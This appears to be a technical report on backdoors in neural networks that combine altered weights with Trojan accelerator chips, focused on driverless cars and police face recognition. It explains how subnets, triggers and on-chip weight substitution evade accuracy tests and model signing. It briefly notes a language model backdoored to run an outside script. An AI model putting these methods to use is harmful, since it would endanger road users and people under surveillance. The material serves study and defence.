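# Deep learning in safety-critical systems: attacks that combine hardware and software, and the assurance they call for

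## Deep learning in cars and surveillance, and who supplies its parts

Deep learning is a method for training computers to recognise things from examples. Engineers run a program called a neural network over a large set of labelled pictures, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The engineers don't have to write rules for what a stop sign or a face looks like. Driverless cars use neural networks to find lanes, signs and pedestrians in camera images, and police forces use them to compare passing faces with those of wanted people.

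Neural networks in cars and surveillance systems often run on an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip that runs them quickly and on little power. The network and the chip rarely come from the same company. One firm trains the network, another writes the software that converts it for the chip, and several more design and make the chip. Each firm can test its own part, but passing these tests doesn't guarantee that the assembled system is safe. Some attacks go undetected because the harmful behaviour appears only when an altered network runs on an altered chip.

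### What a neural network computes

A network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In symbols, a neuron computes f(w·x + b), where x stands for the inputs, w for the weights, b for the bias and f for the rule. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a network as nested functions, f₁(f₂(f₃(…))), in which each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. Training sets the weights and biases, and people in the field often call both "the weights".

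This example network is small enough to work out by hand. It takes two numbers about a patch of a camera image, the amount of red (0.8) and the amount of blue (0.3), and classifies the patch as one of two kinds of sign.

| Step | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | (2 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0.3) − 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Neuron B | (−1 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.3) | −0.2, which the rule turns into 0 |
| Score for "stop sign" | (1.5 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0) | 1.2 |
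| Score for "parking sign" | (−0.5 × 0.8) + (2 × 0) + 0.6 | 0.2 |

The last two rows are the class scores, and the highest score is the network's answer, here "stop sign". Someone could make this answer wrong by changing the weight 1.5 to 0.1, so that the stop sign scores 0.08 and loses, or by leaving the weights alone and altering the chip so that it adds 2 to the parking score. An inspector who compares the weights with a trusted copy will find the first change but not the second.

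Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and nobody can say what most of them are for. According to Jin and colleagues, hidden behaviour can fit into a network because many neurons are redundant and many have no function that an analyst can identify.

### Why cars and cameras do the sums themselves

*Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) gives delay and privacy as the two reasons for computing on the device rather than in a data centre. A car at 100 km/h covers almost 28 metres a second, so it would travel nearly three metres if it waited a tenth of a second for a data centre to process its pictures, and further if it lost the connection. Privacy matters most for surveillance, where the alternative is to send the face of every passer-by over a network.

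Power is the other constraint. Li and colleagues cite an early accelerator design, DianNao, that performed 452 billion operations a second on less than half a watt. The chipmaker NVIDIA says a fully autonomous car needs up to 100 times as much computing as advanced vehicles now in production. Makers of cars, phones and cameras therefore use specialised chips, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026). Some are ASICs, whose circuits are fixed for one job, and others are FPGAs, whose circuits the owner can rearrange after manufacture. Many of these chips come from outside design houses and foundries.

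### From training data to a working chip

For a traffic-sign recogniser, a data supplier collects and labels photographs of signs, and can therefore influence what the network learns. A model provider then designs and trains the network, often on somebody else's computers. Jin and colleagues point out that customers of commercial training platforms receive a finished model but cannot see what happened to the data or the weights in between. The training software itself uses libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which other parties write.

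The finished model is usually too large for a small chip, so software called a toolchain compresses, converts and compiles it for a particular accelerator. Compression can mean pruning, which deletes weights that matter little, or quantisation, which rounds weights, for example from 0.7312 to 0.73. Compilation turns the network into a schedule of operations for the chip's arithmetic units. A customer cannot check this step by comparing the files before and after, because even a toolchain that nobody has tampered with changes nearly every number. The customer has to compare how the two versions behave, and can do so only on the inputs that somebody thought to try.

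The same company often makes both the toolchain and the chip. Li and colleagues mention DeePhi, which supplied both an accelerator and the tool that compressed models for it. This makes commercial sense, but it also gives one company control over two links in the supply chain.

The chip has its own supply chain. Designers license ready-made circuit blocks and fit them into larger products, so a single processor can contain the work of several firms that the buyer never deals with, as Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) explains. A foundry then makes the silicon and could alter it.

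The integrator, typically the vehicle maker or one of its large suppliers, then puts the chip, memory, cameras and software together. In NVIDIA's account, developers train a model on one computer, validate it in simulation on a second and install it on a third, in the car. The simulation can reveal a great deal about the model, but not a fault that comes only from the car's own chip. After the sale, workshops replace control units and load new software, and manufacturers send updates over the air for as long as the car is in use. By its fifth year, a car may therefore be running a combination of hardware and software that nobody approved.

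Surveillance systems also combine parts from different organisations. In a trial at London railway stations, British Transport Police provided the watchlist and the site for the cameras, and the Japanese company NEC supplied the matching algorithm, NeoFace M40, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

### Backdoors, Trojans and collaborative attacks

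A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give a wrong answer when a chosen condition holds. The condition is called the trigger and the effect the payload. The classic trigger is a small coloured square in the corner of a picture, but a trigger can be almost anything. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, who changed ten neurons in a language model with eight billion weights. The model worked normally on a programming job until a server returned a "connection refused" error, and then it ran an outside script. Researchers judge a backdoor by two figures, and an attacker wants both to be high. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that get the attacker's chosen wrong answer, and the clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

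A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit, made during its design or manufacture. It too has a trigger and a payload. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Florida planted one in a building block of an encryption chip to test their own checking tool. The trigger was an exact sequence of three bytes in the data stream, and the payload leaked the secret key one bit at a time through a status light. Random data has about a six in a hundred million chance of matching the sequence on each clock cycle, so a simulation of a million random cycles would miss it about 94% of the time.

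In a collaborative attack, the effect depends on both the software (model, toolchain or program) and the hardware. Jin and colleagues sort attacks by where they enter: training data, model, software library, individual neurons or hardware. A collaborative attack combines hardware with at least one of the other entry points, because each half is weak alone. Li and colleagues, whose Hu-Fu attack combined retrained weights with an altered accelerator, argue that a hardware Trojan can crash a system or swap two of its answers but cannot make a network mistake a stranger for a particular employee. A backdoor in the weights can do that, but it usually requires the attacker to tamper with the picture. Attacks that work through the camera image alone, such as stickers on a road sign or patterned glasses, leave the model and chip untouched and are a separate subject.

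### Safety, security and the assurance argument

Engineers distinguish safety, which concerns accidental failures such as a broken connection or a fogged sensor, from security, which concerns people who want the system to fail. Functional safety is a narrower term, meaning freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. Safety and security have separate standards, and NVIDIA's list for its own inspection laboratory has different entries for functional safety (ISO 26262) and cybersecurity (ISO 21434).

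Suppose that two faults each occur independently about once in a million hours, and that only the two together cause a crash. A safety engineer multiplies the probabilities, gets one in a trillion for any given hour, and can reasonably set the risk aside. But an attacker who plants both faults also makes them coincide, so they are no longer independent and multiplying their probabilities doesn't give the probability of a crash.

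In an assurance argument, a manufacturer documents a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. For the sign recogniser, the main claim might be that the car reads traffic signs well enough to drive in a certain city. The supporting evidence would be the model provider's accuracy tests, the toolchain vendor's evidence that the compressed network agrees with the original, and the chipmaker's evidence that the circuits calculate as specified. All of that evidence can be sound while the main claim is false. The argument also needs a claim about what this network does on this chip, including under conditions that no tester chose, and that claim is much harder to support.

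### How widely these systems run in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million each quarter. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) takes these figures from the company's safety data, which cover five US cities. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo has about 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*. Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities in China and abroad by October and passed 390 million kilometres by the end of that month, according to 杨 (2026), whose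 *百度Q3财报* draws on the company's quarterly results. Baidu's total is for autonomous kilometres, a looser measure than Waymo's miles with nobody at the wheel.

In Waymo's data, its cars also had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence about accidents but not about dormant backdoors, which would not affect the crash record until someone triggered them.

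London has unusually detailed figures on live face recognition. The daily estimates in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR DEPLOYMENTS 2026* (2026) add up to about 4.0 million faces from January to August, close to the 4.2 million that Biometric Update gives for the whole of 2025. These figures count sightings, so a person who passes twice is counted twice. On 23 April, near Tottenham Court Road station, the cameras picked up an estimated 55,970 faces in six and a half hours, compared them with a watchlist of 17,905 people and produced 14 alerts. The force records true and false alerts but not wanted people who passed without triggering one, so a backdoor that hid a single person from the system would not show up in the table.

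The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) refers to an £11 million investment to triple the number of face-recognition vans in England and Wales. Independent testers have examined one part of the government-funded vans, the algorithm. British forces also make more than 300,000 searches of recorded images a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Sampson notes in *Can police facial recognition regulation bring meaningful reform to biometric surveillance?* that Western Australia's police scanned 1,380,882 faces with 100 cameras in a five-month trial.

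### Demonstrations, and no documented attack

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a collaborative attack on a deep-learning accelerator in service, but news reports from the past half-year describe demonstrations. In October, the security firm Eclypsium changed a chatbot's weights through the underlying server hardware in under a minute. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* adds that the attacker first needs access to a management component of the server, and that certain protections must be off. In November, the firm CertiK demonstrated a backdoor that activates only on particular hardware because it exploits small differences in how chips handle decimal numbers, according to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026). Counterfeit chips do reach real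 distribution channels, according to Osborne's *AI’s hidden attack surface* (2026), though a counterfeit is not necessarily a Trojan.

It is unclear how reassuring the lack of known incidents should be. These attacks require control over two links of the supply chain, which few people have, and nobody may have tried one. But a successful attack would look like an ordinary recognition error, and an investigator would have little reason to suspect the chip. Either way, an assessor cannot estimate the likelihood of an attack from past cases, and has to consider who has access to which parts and what that access allows them to do.

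## The 2018 Hu-Fu experiment

In 2018 Li and colleagues, engineers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, worked out what a dishonest supplier could do with control over both the accelerator and the toolchain. They named this a hardware-software collaborative attack and called their version Hu-Fu. Their examples came from autonomous driving and surveillance. Their central argument was that an attacker gains more from combining hardware and software than from using either alone. Part of that argument still holds, but later experiments have contradicted some of its premises. The design is now mainly of historical interest because newer attacks make far smaller changes to the network.

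### The argument for attacking two levels

The supplier in this scenario can alter the circuit and retrain the network before delivery. After delivery, it cannot control the pictures the camera takes, and its changes must pass the customer's tests.

Li and colleagues thought a hardware Trojan was too crude to get a particular stranger accepted as an employee, or to lower accuracy so slightly that nobody noticed. A backdoor in the weights could do both, but it usually needed an altered picture, which might expose the attacker. If the trigger is ordinary reading glasses, the system will misidentify many innocent people who wear them and somebody will investigate, while a guard will stop anyone wearing clown glasses.

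Hu-Fu splits the attack between the network's weights, which contain the misbehaviour, and the chip, which controls when it is activated. The misbehaviour can be as specific as the attacker likes, and nobody has to alter a picture to trigger it. Li and colleagues proposed three uses, which were slightly reducing accuracy, swapping two classes, and accepting a stranger as someone with access rights. They published results for the second and third.

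### A smaller network inside the network

An engineer can usually remove, or prune, some of a network's weights and the network will still work, so some of the weights can form a smaller working network by themselves. Li and colleagues call this smaller network the subnet, and they trained it first. They set all the other weights to zero and taught the subnet wrong answers, for example by swapping the labels of two classes. Then they froze the subnet and trained the other weights on correct data until the whole network gave the right answers.

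On an unaltered chip, or on the altered chip with the trigger off, the network uses all its weights and behaves normally. When the trigger fires, the altered circuit replaces the contributions of the weights outside the subnet with zeros, so only the subnet determines the output.

Suppose that a network gives each photograph a single score for "authorised employee". For a stranger's photograph, the subnet contributes +3 and the remaining weights contribute −4, so the total is −1 and the system turns the stranger away. When the trigger is on, the −4 disappears, the score rises to +3, and the system accepts the stranger. A real network does this across many layers, so the result is not a single subtraction, but the remaining weights still counteract the subnet until the chip removes them.

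The subnet has to suit the chip. Image networks consist mostly of convolution layers, which slide small grids of weights across the picture, and accelerators differ in which of these calculations they do at the same time. For accelerators that process a whole three-by-three grid at once, Li and colleagues used the five weights in each grid that form a cross. For those that process several input channels at once, they used two channels out of every eight (a channel is one of the maps of numbers that a layer receives, such as the red part of a picture). A larger subnet makes the malicious behaviour more reliable but leaves fewer weights to restore the normal answers.

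### Aeroplanes, cars and a stranger

Li and colleagues tested both layouts with ResNet-20, a small standard image network, on two image datasets. CIFAR-10 is a public collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. YouTube Faces is a collection of faces from online videos.

| Test | Layout | Accuracy of the clean network | Accuracy with the trigger off | Attack success rate with the trigger on |
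|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and cars exchanged | Cross | 91.79% | 91.78% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and cars exchanged | Channel | 91.79% | 91.61% | 70.4% |
| YouTube Faces, two people exchanged | Cross | 99.40% | 99.51% | 100% |
| YouTube Faces, two people exchanged | Channel | 99.40% | 99.38% | 100% |
| YouTube Faces, stranger accepted | Cross | 99.40% | 99.37% | 78.9% |
| YouTube Faces, stranger accepted | Channel | 99.40% | 99.48% | 70% |

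In the first row, the gap between 91.79% and 91.78% is one picture in the 10,000-picture test set. With the trigger on, the network classified 95.2% of the aeroplanes as cars and 90.1% of the cars as aeroplanes, which gives the mean success rate of 92.6%. The channel layout did worse, with 56.9% and 84.0%, because removing whole channels damages a network more than removing single weights. With the trigger off, it also misclassified 18 more pictures than the clean network.

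The perfect scores on faces are based on very few test images. After discarding people with too few images, Li and colleagues had 1,283 people with 100 images each, and they kept a tenth of the images for testing. That leaves about ten test images per person, or 20 for an attack that swaps two people. An attack with a true success rate of only 86% would still succeed on all 20 images about 5% of the time.

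For the last test, they removed the Mexican politician Andrés Manuel López Obrador from the training data. Then they gave the subnet ten pictures of him labelled "Frank Beamer", an American football coach who was in the data. In their scenario, Beamer has access to every system in the building and López Obrador has access to none. With the trigger on, the cross layout identified López Obrador as Beamer in 78.9% of pictures, with an average confidence of 0.92.

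The percentages are consistent with a test on the 90 remaining pictures of him, so 78.9% would be 71 pictures. If so, the network also classified him as Beamer in 11 of the 90 with the trigger off. In the channel layout, it did so in 63 pictures with the trigger on and 40 with it off, so the attack there was barely dormant. The average confidence of 0.75 was also low. Another group using the same face dataset accepted a match only above 0.85, and a door lock with that threshold would often have stayed shut.

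This was the only test that needed the collaboration. Li and colleagues write that hardware alone can swap two scores, so the 92.6% and 100% in their abstract measure something a much simpler attack could also do. The figures for the attack they considered impossible in hardware are 78.9% and 70%.

Li and colleagues ran the experiments in TensorFlow and did not report a run on a physical accelerator. A simple simulation suggested that the altered circuit would take almost no extra space on an FPGA. The images were all 32 pixels wide, far coarser than those from a car's camera, and none showed a road scene. They did not test any defence and left that to future work.

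### Why the accuracy test passes

An altered chip and network together compute two functions, f₀ with the trigger off and f₁ with it on. An accuracy test runs labelled pictures through the system and counts the right answers, so with the trigger off it estimates the probability that f₀(x) = y, where x is a picture and y its correct label. That estimate doesn't depend on f₁, so if the attacker changes f₁ to swap cats and dogs instead of aeroplanes and cars, the score stays the same as long as f₀ does.

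Testing on more pictures doesn't help, because it only measures f₀ more precisely. The small differences that remain wouldn't look odd to a tester either. For a network that is right about 92% of the time, the random choice of 10,000 test pictures moves the score by about 0.27 percentage points (one standard error), or 27 pictures. With Hu-Fu, the network got one fewer picture right in one layout and 18 fewer in the other. On faces, the altered network sometimes did slightly better than the clean one.

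If the trigger were on, the same test would expose the attack at once, because the network would misclassify almost every aeroplane and car and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 would drop to about 73%. The test therefore reveals the attack only if the trigger fires while it is running, and the attacker chooses the trigger.

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) shows how easily a test can miss a Trojan. The experiment attacked FINN, an open-source toolchain that turns a trained network into an FPGA circuit. The Trojan counts pictures and acts only after a certain number. FINN's own check runs one picture and then resets the circuit, so the count never gets high enough to trigger the Trojan. On a real FPGA board, the most severe version cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.19% to 10.00%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

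Even a trigger that fires during testing may go unnoticed. *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) describes a trigger that responds to rare values inside the network. It fired on 20 of 1,000 test pictures. Each firing spoils only the next answer, so accuracy falls by at most two percentage points. A customer who doesn't know the clean system's exact accuracy could easily accept the lower figure.

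### Is a hardware Trojan crude on its own?

In June 2018, the same year as Hu-Fu, Clements and Lao (2018) also presented a hardware-only attack in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, which they believed to be the first on a neural network. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, credit both them and the Hu-Fu group with the idea.

Clements and Lao, at Clemson University, altered the circuits of a few neurons and left the weights unchanged. The attacker picks one picture and calculates which activations would have to change, and by how much, for the network to give the wrong answer. The altered circuits make those changes only when the activations match the ones that this picture produces. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, altering about 23 of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth layer (0.39%) caused a chosen test picture to be classified as a chosen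 wrong digit 99% of the time. If any wrong digit was acceptable, about two neurons (0.03%) were enough. (The abstract gives the 0.03% figure for a chosen wrong digit, but the results section gives it for any wrong digit.) The network's answers to all the other test pictures stayed the same.

The attack is fairly sophisticated but narrow, because the Trojan reacts only to one picture and others very like it. A person walking past a camera never produces the same picture twice, and Odetola and colleagues point out that the attacker can't be sure anyone will ever show the system the right one. The experiment was also done in software, with only a sketch of the circuits.

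Other early designs have the same weakness. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. A 2018 attack by Ye, Hu and Li compares a small patch of the picture with a stored pattern. The Trojan in *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues) checks for statistical features of a particular input, such as its balance of black and white. Amgain and colleagues judge that all of these designs would need much more circuitry to recognise a varied set of pictures.

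Contrary to Li and colleagues' claim, Ahmed and colleagues showed that hardware can cause a slight loss of accuracy. Across the versions they tried, the loss ranged from 0.90 to 82.84 percentage points, with the model and its weights unchanged. The mildest version had an effect close to what Li and colleagues had said only a collaborative attack could produce.

The claim about the stranger was also too strong. One of Ahmed and colleagues' Trojans adds a large number to the score of one class, so the network chooses that class whatever the picture shows. If the class were "Frank Beamer" in a face-recognition system, the network would identify everybody as him, including the stranger. Odetola and colleagues' Trojan replaces the next camera picture with a stored one. A stored photograph of an employee would presumably cause the network to identify the stranger as that employee, although they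 tested the Trojan only on digits and CIFAR-10.

But a simple Trojan that makes the system call everybody Frank Beamer will soon be noticed, so the attacker has to switch it on just as the stranger reaches the door and off straight afterwards. Hu-Fu doesn't need such exact timing, because the network itself picks out the stranger. With the trigger on, the cross layout still identified 99.17% of the test faces correctly, so the trigger could have stayed on for days while the other employees came and went as usual. Warnecke and colleagues later achieved similar selectivity from inside a chip by having it substitute a few altered weights, although their attack needs a pattern in the picture.

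### Does a model backdoor need an altered picture?

For their point about reading glasses, Li and colleagues cite *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), which already contained a counterexample. That paper used the same face collection and is the source of the 0.85 threshold mentioned above. In one of its attacks, the trigger is a photograph of a face. Chen, Liu and colleagues added five slightly noisy copies of the photograph, labelled with another person's name, to about 600,000 training images. The trained network then gave the wrong name for the photograph and for new noisy copies every time, in all ten repetitions. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a clean network.

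Noisy copies of one photograph are a much easier target than a living person, so this weakened the premise only slightly. Chen and colleagues also weakened the objection about innocent people in glasses, since the backdoor never activated when they tried glasses other than the pair they had used as the trigger.

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) showed in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* that a backdoor in the weights can work on unaltered photographs of a chosen person. They changed only the last layer of a face-recognition network, using a simple calculation and some pictures of the person, with no further training. The network decides whether two photographs show the same person, which is closer to how a watchlist camera works than Hu-Fu's fixed list of names is.

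One version of the backdoor prevents the network from recognizing a chosen person. For ten celebrities, the network failed to match two pictures of the same person between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time. Another version makes the network treat two people as the same person, and it matched Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson in 98.47% of comparisons. Accuracy for everybody else usually fell by less than 0.05%. The result resembles Hu-Fu's example of a stranger at the door, but the success rate is higher and the chip is unmodified. In 2018, the same year as Hu-Fu, Dumford and Scheirer had also planted backdoors in face recognition by changing weights, in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*.

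### What the chip still adds

A backdoor in the weights alone is always on, but the chip lets the attacker switch it on and off. How useful this is depends on the target. A company that tests its door camera with photographs of its own staff won't include the stranger who triggers the backdoor, so the backdoor can stay on during the test without being noticed. The switch is essential if the backdoor makes a car confuse two road signs, because any sensible test would include both signs and reveal the error. Driving therefore shows the usefulness of the collaborative attack better than the face-recognition scenario that Li and colleagues demonstrated.

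Somebody or something also has to operate the switch. The simplest trigger that Li and colleagues describe is a wire to one of the chip's pins. Amgain and colleagues object that this requires physical access to the device while it is in use, which rules out most remote attacks, and that five out of nine weights is a large share of a network to set aside. The objection about weights applies to the cross layout as tested. The objection about access is fair to the wire but not to the whole idea, because Li and colleagues also mention triggers that respond to voltage, to a sensor or to a sequence of events inside the chip. They built none of these, and their estimate of almost no extra circuitry assumes the wire. Amgain and colleagues' own attack needs no wire and changes at most three neurons, but its trigger is a pattern in the picture, which Li and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

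## The dormant Trojan in a traffic-sign recogniser

Hu-Fu requires a supplier to have the network already when designing the chip, and few suppliers do. Most accelerators are made before the networks they will run are trained, and software updates change a car's network while the chip stays the same. A Trojan designed for one network would therefore usually end up on a chip that runs a different one.

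Warnecke and colleagues found a way round this in *Evil from Within* (released in 2023, published in final form in 2024). Their Trojan contains no altered weights when the chip leaves the factory. Once the chip is in a car, the attacker loads the Trojan with altered versions of a few weights from the car's model, and the chip uses these in place of the originals. The model file in the car stays unchanged. They built the Trojan into the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator design that now belongs to AMD. When the picture contained a particular patch, a traffic-sign recogniser then classified stop signs as right-of-way signs, which tell drivers that they have priority.

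### Making the backdoor small enough

An accelerator like the DPU cannot hold a whole network at once. The main processor sends it some of the weights, the accelerator does the arithmetic, and then the processor sends the next batch. The chip has no record of which network it is running. A Trojan therefore has room for only a few replacement weights, and must use the incoming data to locate the weights they should replace.

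Existing backdoors changed too many weights for this Trojan. A 2018 method by Liu and colleagues had to change 1,092 weights with a trigger patch covering 2.25% of the picture. Warnecke and colleagues reduced this to 80 by retraining only the last layer, penalising departures from the original weights and discarding the changes that mattered least. Their attacker has no access to the training data, so they used 30 photographs of stop signs that they took in their own city.

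Rounding can also increase the number of values the Trojan must replace. The DPU's toolchain stores each weight as one of 256 whole numbers, which represent evenly spaced values between the smallest weight and the largest. If the weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, each step is about 0.004, and a weight of 0.3 lies about 76 steps above zero. Raising a single weight to 1.5 doubles the step size, so the weight of 0.3 is now only about 38 steps above zero. Nearly every stored number changes, and the Trojan would have to replace them all. When Warnecke and colleagues penalised only the number of changes, they needed to alter just two weights for the largest patch, but 43,739 stored numbers differed after rounding. When they penalised the total size of the changes, they altered seven weights, and seven stored numbers differed after rounding.

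The patch matters as much as the method. These are the numbers of changed weights needed for a 90% success rate in software:

| Share of the picture that the patch covers | Liu and colleagues' method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 1,339 | 617 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 | 80 |
| 4.00% | 87 | 63 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 7 |

These figures are for one network, VGG-16. It needed 80 changes for the 2.25% patch, while three networks with larger last layers needed between 499 and 654. A face-recognition network that could recognise 2,622 people needed only five changes, with a patch covering 7% of the picture, and lost 0.80 percentage points of accuracy. An assessor therefore can't assume that backdoors of this kind always need about the same number of changes.

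### Four stages, possibly four culprits

An attacker inserts the Trojan while the accelerator is being designed or manufactured, adding a small memory for the replacement weights, circuitry that controls when they are used, and a hidden way of writing to that memory later. The attacker could be one of the accelerator's designers, a supplier of circuit blocks, a thief who intercepts design files in transit between companies, or the foundry. An outsider might also manage it, because the DPU's design is available online in encrypted form, and Warnecke and colleagues point to known weaknesses in the encryption standard that would let someone decrypt the design, change it and encrypt it again.

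The attacker needs a copy of the trained model to compute the backdoor, either from inside the company that trained it or from a car. The DPU's toolchain writes compiled models in an undocumented format. This slowed the researchers down, but they worked out how to read the weights by compiling their own models and comparing the files.

Somebody then has to load the altered weights into the chip. Warnecke and colleagues suggest this could happen during a routine workshop inspection or a break-in, or through remote access, an over-the-air update or an insider at the company that installs the model. Carrying out the attack requires no further access to the car, but somebody still has to put the patch on a sign.

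A different party could carry out each stage without knowing about the others. For example, a chip engineer might add an unexplained block of circuitry without learning that the attack involves stop signs. The attacker could also put the empty Trojan in every car of a series and load the backdoor into just one. A laboratory that tested ten of the other cars on patched signs would find nothing wrong.

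### Results on the chip

Warnecke and colleagues ran the altered accelerator on an FPGA development board. The clean network recognised 97.43% of the test pictures correctly before rounding and 94.49% after it. With the backdoor, accuracy stayed at about 94% however many weights they replaced. A customer who checked the accuracy would correctly attribute the drop of three percentage points to rounding.

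The attack worked less well on the chip than in software because rounding weakened the seven-weight backdoor. The researchers therefore tried replacing more weights, up to 100. With 30 replaced, the network read 78.15% of the patched stop signs as right-of-way signs, and beyond 40 the rate levelled off at about 83%. They chose 30 as a compromise between success rate and circuit size.

The abstract describes the attack as reliable, but its success rate of 78.15% means it fails on more than one patched sign in five. That rate was probably measured on fewer than 150 pictures, because the test set has about 6,300 pictures and stop signs make up about 2% of the German dataset it comes from. Sampling error alone could move the rate by about seven percentage points either way.

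A car's camera captures the same sign in many frames, which could help the attacker or the driver. If nine frames were independent and the software took a majority vote, an attack that succeeds on 78% of frames would make the vote wrong about 97% of the time. But the frames show the same sign with the same patch in the same light, so an attack that fails on one frame will often fail on the rest. Warnecke and colleagues tested still pictures with a digital patch and did not test stickers, a camera or a moving car. A car that checks the software's reading against a map of stop signs might also detect the error.

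The patch is also hard to hide. It measures 50 by 50 pixels in 200-by-200-pixel close-ups of single signs, so a passer-by would see it, but might take it for just another sticker.

The changes to the network and the chip are much harder to spot. The 30 changed weights are 0.069% of about 43,700, roughly the number in the last layer. The convolution layers of VGG-16 contain another 14.7 million weights, so the 30 make up less than 0.0003% of the whole network. The Trojan makes the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and adds no clock cycles, so the altered chip is as fast as a clean one. A buyer without a clean copy for comparison can't tell that the circuit has grown. Later, this report describes ways to examine the circuit itself, along with other checks on accelerators.

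Warnecke and colleagues described but did not build the hidden interface that an attacker would need to load the replacement weights on a chip with fixed circuits, and the 0.24% doesn't include it. They used an FPGA, which takes its circuit from a configuration file, and put the weights into the Trojan by installing a new version of that file. An attacker who can replace this file in the field can add the whole Trojan then, without anyone's help at the factory, so the stages of the attack are less distinct on an FPGA.

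### Why the signature still verifies

Model signing relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash. The model provider signs the hash with a secret key, and the car uses the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the file still has the same hash. Altering 30 weights in the file would make this check fail.

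This Trojan leaves the weights file unchanged. The car's software reads and verifies the file, then passes the weights to memory that the processor and the accelerator share. The accelerator fetches them in batches. As a batch arrives, the Trojan replaces a few of the weights, and the accelerator calculates with the altered batch.

| Place | Weights there | Hash check |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's file | Original | Passes |
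| Car's storage | Original | Passes |
| Memory shared with the accelerator | Original | Passes |
| Accelerator's internal memory | 30 replaced during each run | Not possible from outside the chip |

Let θ be the signed weights, δ the Trojan's changes to them and H the hash function. The car compares H(θ) with the signed value of H(θ), so the check passes. The accelerator then classifies the picture x with the altered weights and returns f(x; θ + δ). Because δ never enters the hash, the check would pass even if the Trojan replaced every weight in the network.

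In the small sign network from the introduction, suppose that the chip changes the weight of 1.5 to 0.1 after an inspector has compared the file with a trusted copy. The network then classifies the stop sign as a parking sign, and the inspector has found nothing. Repeating the inspection every minute wouldn't help. Encrypting the model wouldn't help either, because something must decrypt the weights before the accelerator can multiply by them.

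Having the accelerator hash the weights it receives might not detect the substitution, because the hashing circuit would come from the same supplier as the rest of the chip. A dishonest supplier could place the circuit ahead of the substitution, where it would hash only the original weights. Software that scans models for backdoors would also miss the attack, because the file it examines contains no backdoor.

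Signing the model file is still worthwhile because it stops attackers who can alter only that file. On an FPGA, signing can also protect the circuit, which is loaded from a configuration file. A sound signature check on the configuration file would have blocked the loading step as Warnecke and colleagues performed it, unless the attacker had the signing key. However, they warn that such protection is hard to implement and apply correctly. A signature check also would not detect a Trojan that was already in the configuration when it was signed.

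They also propose disarming the Trojan, without having to find it, by changing the order in which the weights reach the accelerator. The Trojan then can't identify the weights it is meant to replace. The order would have to stay secret or change often, because this attacker can extract the model from a car and might recover the order too.

### Who could get both kinds of access

The attacker needs access to the chip's design or manufacture and then, perhaps years later, to the model and the car. Warnecke and colleagues argue that states and multinational companies can get this access. They were more cautious in the 2023 version of the paper, which has a section on limitations that the final version leaves out. There they wrote that the attack might be feasible only for states, though possibly also for other well-organised groups, and that a state could pressure the accelerator's manufacturer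 or infiltrate it.

Their experiment supports the technical half of the argument. A handful of academics altered a commercial accelerator and worked out a proprietary file format, so a state could certainly find people with the skill to do the same. To argue that a state could also get access, they cite long-standing government worries about the chip supply chain and the public money now going into domestic factories. This evidence shows that governments take the danger seriously, but not that anyone has carried out such an attack.

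Amgain and colleagues cite more direct evidence, including a backdoor that researchers found in a military-grade FPGA in 2012 and a 2019 attack on the chip that protects start-up in Cisco's network equipment. Neither is quite a precedent, because the FPGA's manufacturer said the 2012 feature was there for testing, and the Cisco case was a design weakness that let an intruder alter the chip's configuration. But both show that a flaw in security hardware can reach customers and stay in their equipment for years.

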